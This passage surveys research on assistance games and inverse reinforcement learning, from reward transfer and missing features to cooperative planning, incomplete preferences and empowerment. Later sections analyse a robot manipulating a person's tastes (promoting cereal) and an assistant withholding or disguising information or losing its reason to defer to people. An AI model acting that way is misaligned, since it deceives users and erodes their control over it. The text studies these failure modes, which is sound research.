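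Moving a reward to a new setting can cause errors even when the reward is not ambiguous. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) removes the ambiguity by assumption, fixing the average reward in each state under a chosen policy, and studies the errors that remain. If a designer fits the reward in the old setting and then plans with it in the new one, a small error in the fit causes a proportional error in the plan. Solving the fitting and planning problems together cancels this proportional effect, although errors from limited data in either setting remain. Tests in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with the theory.

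This is a further argument against the observe-then-optimise pipeline, since it applies even when only one reward fits the demonstrations. But the joint method needs records of how each new setting behaves, and the designer has to solve the whole problem again for each setting. That loses some of the convenience of learning a reward once and using it anywhere.

### Features the robot lacks

A reward is much easier to identify if we assume that it depends on only a few features. Rolland and colleagues considered a simulated firm in an economy it could not influence. The firm's reward was impossible to identify in general, but once they assumed that it was a weighted sum of three known features, two settings were enough to recover it exactly.

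The assumption can also hide a mistake. A robot that has no feature for carpet predicts the trolley route correctly while the door is shut. It gets no evidence that a feature is missing until the door opens and the person ignores the shortcut.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how much a missing feature could matter. Let $w^*$ be the true reward weights, scaled to length 1, and let the matrix *A* turn the true features into the ones the robot can observe. The *teaching risk* is

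$$\rho(A; w^*) = \max_{Av = 0,\; \lVert v \rVert \le 1} \langle w^*, v \rangle$$

Teaching risk is the largest change in reward that a change of fixed size in the features the robot cannot see could cause. If a person's reward falls by 1 for each step and by 4 for the carpet, a robot that cannot see carpet has a teaching risk of 4/√17, or 0.97 out of a possible 1. A robot that sees carpet but cannot count steps has a risk of only 0.24. Haug and colleagues proved that if the robot closely matches the demonstration on the features it can see, its loss of true reward is at most a small matching error plus the teaching risk times the largest possible difference between two policies' feature totals.

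If the risk is high, a perfect demonstration can be worse than a mediocre one. In one example, five squares in a row are worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a robot can detect only the middle one. An expert goes to the right-hand end and moves back and forth between the two best squares. To the robot, this looks the same as moving between the two worst squares, since both avoid the middle. A teacher who moves between the middle square and the one to its right earns less, but the robot's worst possible mistake is then to move between the middle square and the one to its left.

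The paper's main remedy is to teach the robot new features, starting with the one that lowers the teaching risk most. In the row-of-squares example, a sensor for the right-hand end would reduce the risk from 1 to 0.77. The teacher has to know both the true weights and what the robot can see, which is a lot to expect of a new household robot owner. An engineer could still use the idea to decide which sensor to add first.

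### People who are still finding out what they like

The discussion so far has assumed that the person knows the reward and the robot does not. But people often try things to find out whether they like them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this with a set of options, each of which gives a reward with an unknown probability. In every round, the person asks for an option and the robot provides that one or another. The person then finds out how good it was, but the robot sees only the requests.

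Suppose someone knows that tea pleases them half the time, but does not know that a new coffee would please them 80% of the time. There is a 20% chance that their first cup of coffee disappoints them. If it does, and they always ask for whatever has the best record so far, they will ask for tea every morning from then on. A robot that treats requests as settled preferences will keep serving tea, and neither of them will find out that the coffee is better.

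A robot that knew the person was still learning could occasionally serve coffee again. Chan and colleagues proved that a robot can help a person settle on the best option if the person most often asks for the one with the best record so far. The robot has to keep trying every option, but less and less often, and otherwise provide whatever the person has requested most.

They then simulated people who each learned in one of five ways and chose among four options for 50 rounds. The table shows how the robot changed the number of rounds that gave a reward, compared with having no robot.

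| How the simulated person chooses | Robot models their learning | Robot assumes they already know |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the best option so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| In proportion to the chance that each is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising options they are unsure about | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to the best possible strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

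The robot that ignored the person's learning did worse than no robot in every case but one. The goal of a separate test was to infer how good each option was from a person's first five choices. For three of the five kinds of learner, assuming that the person already knew how good the options were gave a worse estimate than ignoring the choices.

The people who learned best on their own were not the easiest for the robot to help. Switching after every failure is a poor strategy for someone alone, because they keep abandoning good options. But it lets the robot infer exactly how the last round went and keep track of the results. With the robot's help, people who switched this way did almost as well as the best learners did alone.

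A robot that models how people learn may assume the wrong kind of learner. The robot trained to help near-optimal learners made three of the other four kinds worse off. In these simulations, the safest assumption was that people usually pick the best option so far and sometimes a random one, which helped everyone except the near-optimal learners. No real people took part, so the simulations cannot show which kind of learner a designer should expect, or how someone would feel about getting coffee after asking for tea.

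## Computing a cooperative policy and the assumptions it needs

The alternative to the observe-then-optimise pipeline is to solve the assistance game, by finding policies for the person and the robot that together maximise the shared reward. This takes far more computation than fitting one reward and maximising it. It also depends on assumptions about the person, some of which are harder to defend than those of IRL.

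### Turning two players into one planner

A decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, is a game in which the players share a reward but know different things. These games are hard to solve in general because each player has to allow for everything the other might have seen, and the number of possible histories grows with every step. General algorithms take time doubly exponential in the size of the problem.

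An assistance game is easier to solve because the person and the robot see the same states and each other's actions. The only private information is θ, which the person learns at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to reduce the game to an ordinary POMDP with a single planner.

A hypothetical coordinator sees only what both players can see. At each step, it gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "reach for the grinder if you want coffee, and open the tin if you want tea". The person, who knows θ, follows the part of the rule that applies. The coordinator does not know θ, so the hidden state of its problem is the state of the world together with θ. A kitchen with 200 states and 10 possible reward parameters has 200 × 10 = 2,000 hidden states. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also include each player's private history.

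The reduction also shows that the robot can forget most of what has happened. In any POMDP, the best action depends on the past only through the planner's belief about the hidden state. Here the robot observes the state of the world directly, so only θ is uncertain. If two different mornings leave the kitchen in the same state and the robot assigning probability 0.77 to coffee, the same action is best after both.

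A cooperative policy is hard to compute because the coordinator has so many rules to consider. Each rule assigns a human action to every possible θ, so 5 human actions and 10 reward parameters give 5^10, or about 9.8 million, rules. If the robot also has 5 actions, there are nearly 49 million combinations at each step. The coordinator cannot ignore the rewards the person does not have, because an action's meaning depends on what the person would have done under those rewards. For example, the robot can learn that the grass is forbidden from someone keeping to the pavement only if that person would otherwise have walked on the grass.

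### Removing the exponential factor

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the planner does not have to search through these rules. Their method works backwards from the last step, so when it considers the person's next action, it already has a candidate plan σ for how the robot will respond to each one. A person who knows θ can then work out what each action would earn and pick the best. Their choice has no effect on what someone with a different θ would earn under the same plan. The expected reward to come is therefore a sum with a separate choice for each θ:

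$$\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, \max_{a^H} Q(s, \theta, a^H; \sigma)$$

Here *b*(θ) is the robot's belief and *Q* is the reward still to come if the person takes action $a^H$ and the robot follows σ. For ten choices among five actions, each candidate plan requires computing 50 values instead of checking 9.8 million rules. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal.

The same step lets the designer drop the assumption that the person always chooses perfectly. The planner can replace the maximum with an average over the person's likely actions, as long as the probabilities of those actions depend on the *Q* values, which is true in the noisily rational model.

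The researchers tested the method on cooking games, in which a person and a robot each add one ingredient at a time or wait, and score only if they make the recipe the person wants. With two ingredients, the exact methods took this long:

| Possible recipes | Standard planner | Improved planner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 s |

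With three ingredients, the improved planner took five seconds, while the standard one had not finished after two hours. An approximate version handled up to seven ingredients, and one of the solved games had about 10^10 states. In simulated games with three ingredients, the optimal pair always made the right recipe, while an IRL robot paired with a person who ignored it failed up to half the time.

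These problems are still small compared with household tasks, with only a handful of possible goals. The improved planner avoids searching over human rules but still searches over the robot's own plans and the beliefs the robot might reach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider this too slow to run while a robot is working, so they developed their one-round method. AssistanceZero handled its much larger Minecraft problem by learning an approximate policy instead of computing an optimal one.

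### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

Another approach is to let the two players learn to work together by repetition. In the version Ananthakrishnan and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, the person's θ can change each round. The person sees θ and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1, which the assistant also observes. A kitchen robot would need the person to rate every breakfast, information that the robots in earlier sections did not have.

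The researchers measure success by *assistance regret*. Over *T* rounds, this compares what the players earned with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, chosen with knowledge of every θ:

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)})$$

The guarantee holds for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so in the long run the players earn on average at least 63% of what the best fixed pair would have earned. Over *T* rounds, their total shortfall below that level grows no faster than roughly *T*^(3/4), so halving the bound on the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. It takes only about four times as many if the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person communicate a new policy to the assistant through a sequence of actions.

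To see where the 63% comes from, suppose someone has two buttons for ordering breakfast and six possible moods. The robot can assign one tray to each button. Tray A suits moods 1 to 3, tray B suits moods 4 to 6, and tray C suits moods 2 to 5. The best choice is A and B, which together suit all six moods. A robot that first picked the tray that suits the most moods would choose C, and adding either A or B would then bring the total to only five.

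With many buttons and trays, this becomes a hard problem called maximum coverage. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use it to prove that no efficient learning algorithm can guarantee more than 63% in every game unless RP = NP. That would mean fast randomised algorithms could solve a large class of problems widely believed to be intractable. The 63% limit is a worst-case result, and in a small game like this one, the robot could try every pair of trays.

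The guarantee also requires that the sequence of preferences be fixed before play begins. The researchers prove that if the preferences can change in response to earlier rounds, the loss may never approach zero. With three preferences and two signals, for example, the best fixed pair of policies would be right at least two thirds of the time, but an adversary who chose the preferences could limit the learners to being right half the time. The person and the assistant choose their policies separately, so they cannot stay unpredictable to the adversary by randomly switching codes together.

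Being right half the time would still exceed 63% of two thirds, which is 0.42. But with four signals and five preferences, the best fixed pair would be right at least 80% of the time, and 63.2% of 80% is 0.506, which is more than half. In that game, the adversary can therefore defeat even the approximate guarantee.

People's tastes do not usually change in order to frustrate a robot, so this is more a limit on what a designer can promise than a sign that the robot will fail. But the guarantee does not cover someone who gets tired of a breakfast because the robot has learned to serve it.

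### What the two players must already share

In the standard assistance game, both players know the prior over θ. The person needs it to work out what the robot believes and therefore how much to teach. Suppose, as in the block game, that each action the person can take only doubles a literal robot's odds on the right goal. A person who thinks the robot starts with a belief of 0.4 in that goal will expect one action to be enough, because it would raise the belief to 0.57. If the robot actually starts at 0.2, its belief rises only to 0.33, and it pursues the wrong goal after the person has stopped teaching.

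No real owner knows a new robot's prior. A robot can partly make up for this by displaying its belief, as in the shared autonomy study by Hoegerman and colleagues. The learning algorithms for the repeated game do not require a shared prior, but they depend on the reward being visible after every round.

Two players with the same prior may still use different codes, as with the red and blue buttons described earlier. Either code can be optimal, but only if both players use it. This problem doesn't appear in the POMDP reduction because one coordinator chooses both policies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both players in this way is "clearly infeasible in reality", though they suggest that the solution might help train people to be better teachers. They don't explain how two independent players would agree on a code.

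The work on repeated games gives a partial answer. Its proof splits the loss into two parts, one from finding a good joint policy and one from the assistant having to keep up when the person changes strategy. The pair does well if the person changes strategy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly. This division of labour is sensible for a household, where owners shouldn't have to learn a new code after every update to the robot's software. But the "person" in the proof is an algorithm that calculates a good policy for both players and then carries out its own part. It is unclear how closely real people would need to match this algorithm for the robot to learn well.

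### How good the model of the person must be

A policy is optimal only if the person behaves as the model assumes. Malik and colleagues tested what happens when the model is wrong, using simulated people in a cooking game with three ingredients and four recipes. The table shows how often the robot and the simulated person made the correct recipe.

| What the person does | Robot expects perfect teaching | Robot expects noisy teaching | Robot expects perfect literal behaviour | Robot expects noisy literal behaviour |
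|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches perfectly | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches with noise | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Acts literally, without mistakes | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Acts literally, with noise | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The person's behaviour affected the results more than the robot's model of the person did. A robot designed for perfect literal behaviour did as well with teachers as a robot designed for teachers, which supports the earlier case for literal robots. Robots did worst with people who neither taught nor chose carefully, and no model of these people raised the success rate above 48%.

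The researchers also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. They told participants which robot expected teaching and which expected to watch someone do the task normally. With two, three or four possible recipes, people did about equally well with both robots, but with five they succeeded significantly more often with the robot that expected teaching. Ten of the 12 people preferred that robot.

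This is some evidence for pragmatic interpretation with real people, unlike the tile experiment's result. But most participants had technical backgrounds, each game lasted only two steps, and the instructions encouraged people to match each robot's expectations. Still, many said they had behaved similarly with both robots. If so, people may teach without needing to know that the robot expects it.

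Stuart Armstrong makes a more basic criticism in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*. Behaviour depends both on what someone wants and on how well they pursue it, and Armstrong cites a proof that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. Someone who makes tea every morning may like tea, or may prefer coffee and make tea out of habit. The noisily rational model assumes that a consistent choice reflects a preference. A commenter replied that if people are irrational or cannot work out what they want, we can hardly expect an AI to work it out. This is a fair reply to a demand for perfect inference, but a designer still has to decide which habits the robot should treat as mistakes, and must base that decision on something other than the recordings.

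### When the robot can change what the person wants

The assistance game also treats θ as fixed, which Armstrong argues could allow the robot to manipulate the person. Before the person has revealed anything about their preferences, the robot might be able to change what they will pursue from then on. Armstrong's examples include trickery, drugs and effective propaganda. If the robot learns the reward from the person's later behaviour, it can choose which reward it will learn.

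Suppose someone likes porridge, and the robot can make porridge that is worth 6 to them. It could also spend its first week promoting a sugary cereal. The person would then ask for cereal every morning, and the robot would read this as a preference worth 9, although the cereal is worth only 2 by the person's original tastes. A robot that took those tastes as fixed, and understood that promoting the cereal would change only the person's behaviour, would not promote it. But another commenter pointed out that the standard game may be unable to represent this, because the robot can see the whole state of the world, so the state cannot include a hidden part of the person's mind that the robot could alter.

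One possible repair is to let the reward depend on the entire history, so that the person's reward would be something like "porridge if nobody has promoted cereal to me, and cereal otherwise". The person would then be rational throughout, and the robot would count as having learned their reward instead of changing it. Armstrong objects that the person does not actually have this compound reward, that the robot still decides in practice which half applies, and that the person's behaviour does not show how the two halves compare.

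The breakfast example illustrates the last objection. Halving the values in the cereal half would not change what the person does, because they would still prefer cereal after the promotion. But the cereal would be worth 4.5, less than the porridge at 6, so the robot would no longer promote it. Whether the robot manipulates the person would therefore depend on its prior about the scale of the two halves. A designer could set the scales so that the robot gains nothing by switching. But Armstrong points out that the robot would first have to recognise which rewards are compound, and any ordinary reward can be rewritten as a mixture of others.

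The commenter who defended assistance games suggested that these failings were minor, but Armstrong replied that the problem was fundamental. The defence works better for ordinary indecision than for manipulation, because a robot that manipulates someone has caused the confusion it then has to interpret. A designer could have the robot give more weight to what the person wanted before the robot arrived, but it would then be slow to accept a real change of mind.

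### People who cannot rank their options

A single reward can represent a person's preferences only if the person can compare any two outcomes. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that people often cannot, because they care about several things and have no settled way to trade them off.

For example, suppose someone rates pancakes 9 for taste and 3 for health, and porridge 4 for taste and 8 for health. If the robot makes them choose, they give taste a weight of *w* and health a weight of 1 − *w*. Pancakes then score 3 + 6*w* and porridge scores 8 − 4*w*, so they choose pancakes whenever *w* is above 0.5. If *w* moves above and below 0.5 from day to day, their choice changes with it.

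A robot that assumes one reward will conclude that the two breakfasts are worth about the same and that the person chooses noisily. The second conclusion is wrong. If the same person had to choose between the porridge and a burnt version that is 1 point worse for both taste and health, they would always refuse the burnt porridge, because it is worse whatever weight they use. A noisily rational person with α = 1 would choose it 27% of the time.

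This mistake can affect whether the robot defers to people. As in the original off-switch game, a robot that is certain about the reward has no reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a rational person forced to choose between options they cannot compare can appear to make mistakes, so the robot may lose its reason to defer to them. The researchers point out that developers who train language models on human preferences usually force such choices.

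To remedy this, Benavoli and colleagues let people answer that they cannot compare two options, and have the robot learn several rewards at once. They prove that deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, meaning that no alternative is better by every measure. The guarantee is modest, because the robot may still have no reason to prefer deferring. They also expect a robot with several rewards to be more uncertain and to defer more often. Someone who cannot choose between pancakes and porridge may not welcome being asked again, and the robot still needs a rule for what to serve.

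### When each side sees only part of the situation

The POMDP reduction depends on both players seeing everything except θ. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies the more realistic case in which each may see something the other does not. These games are as hard as general Dec-POMDPs, so the reduction no longer applies. The robot can also have reasons to hide information from the person, even when it fully shares their reward.

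The first reason is to pass on what the robot knows. In the paper's example, someone asks for a list of the available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with their other software. If it cannot tell them, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. A kitchen robot might similarly put away jars of spoiled jam. Hiding a jar takes information from someone who doesn't know why it is missing, but a person who knows the robot's rule can tell that every jar on the shelf is safe.

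Emmons and colleagues prove that this reason no longer applies if the assistant can send the person unlimited messages without penalty. They doubt that messages would fully remove it in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

The second reason is to find out what the person wants. Suppose an assistant will later have to choose between two types of computer for someone, but both machines available today are the same type. The assistant could make one look like the other type and watch which the person picks, though asking directly would be better. The researchers show that the incentive to do this goes away when both sides can communicate freely, which is a good argument for giving a household robot a way to ask questions and understand the answers.

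The third reason comes from modelling the person as noisily rational. Suppose one of two options is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact value, and a short summary only identifies the better option. With the summary, the person compares an average of 4 with 0. If α = 1, they choose correctly 98% of the time and earn 3.93 on average. With the manual, they choose correctly 73% of the time when the better option is worth 1 and almost always when it is worth 7, so they earn 3.86 on average. The assistant therefore does better by withholding the manual.

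This result depends heavily on the noise model. A real person who has read that the first option is better would probably choose it whether it was worth 1 or 7. An assistant that hid the manual because of the noise model would then withhold information for no benefit. A reviewer should therefore check whether a robot's model of human error gives the robot a reason to tell people less.

### Helping without inferring a reward

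Since so many of these problems come from inferring the reward, some researchers have tried to do without it. The AvE assistant mentioned earlier tries to increase the person's influence over what happens next, which researchers call *empowerment*, but its method of estimating influence from random actions does not scale well. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a version for larger problems. They measure influence by how much the person's current action $a^H$ reveals about a later state $s^+$:

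$$I(a^H; s^+ \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}\right]$$

For example, suppose someone in a hallway tries to turn left or right equally often, but a box blocks the way to the right, so they always end up in the room on the left. Knowing their action doesn't help predict where they will be, so the measure is 0. If the robot moves the box, knowing their action is enough to predict which of two rooms they will reach, and the measure rises to 1 bit. If they turn right only 10% of the time, moving the box raises it to only 0.47 bits. The researchers call this *effective empowerment* because it depends on what the person does, not on everything they could do.

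The robot learns two models that predict later states, one that uses the person's action and one that ignores it. It earns more reward when knowing the action improves the prediction. This reward accumulates over time, so the robot can also gain by preparing for influence the person will have later.

Myers and colleagues prove that high empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward for a noisily rational person if the robot looks far enough ahead, every state is reachable, and the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. The last condition is unrealistic in a kitchen, because almost no one wants certain states, such as a flooded floor.

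They tested the method in the cooking game Overcooked with a simulated partner trained to imitate human players. The table gives the average score in three kitchen layouts.

| Layout | Myers and colleagues' method | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

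The empowerment method scored highest in every layout. In Coordination Ring, it learned to wait until its partner put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. But the reward-inference assistant was no better than random in one layout, barely better in another and much worse in the third, so beating it is weak evidence of how empowerment would compare with a well-designed assistance-game robot. The experiments also involved no real people, and the method needs to observe the person's actions, which is harder in a home than in a game.

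People do not always want more influence. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple deciding to have a child, which will limit where they can go on holiday, but an assistant should not try to stop them. They also warn that a designer must decide whose influence to increase, and that someone could reverse the objective to reduce an opponent's influence.

Someone trying to eat less sugar might want the robot to lock the biscuit tin and refuse to open it before dinner. Locking it limits what the person can do that afternoon, so a robot that aimed only to increase their influence could have a reason to leave it unlocked. To know that it should lock the tin, the robot would have to learn something about what the person wants.
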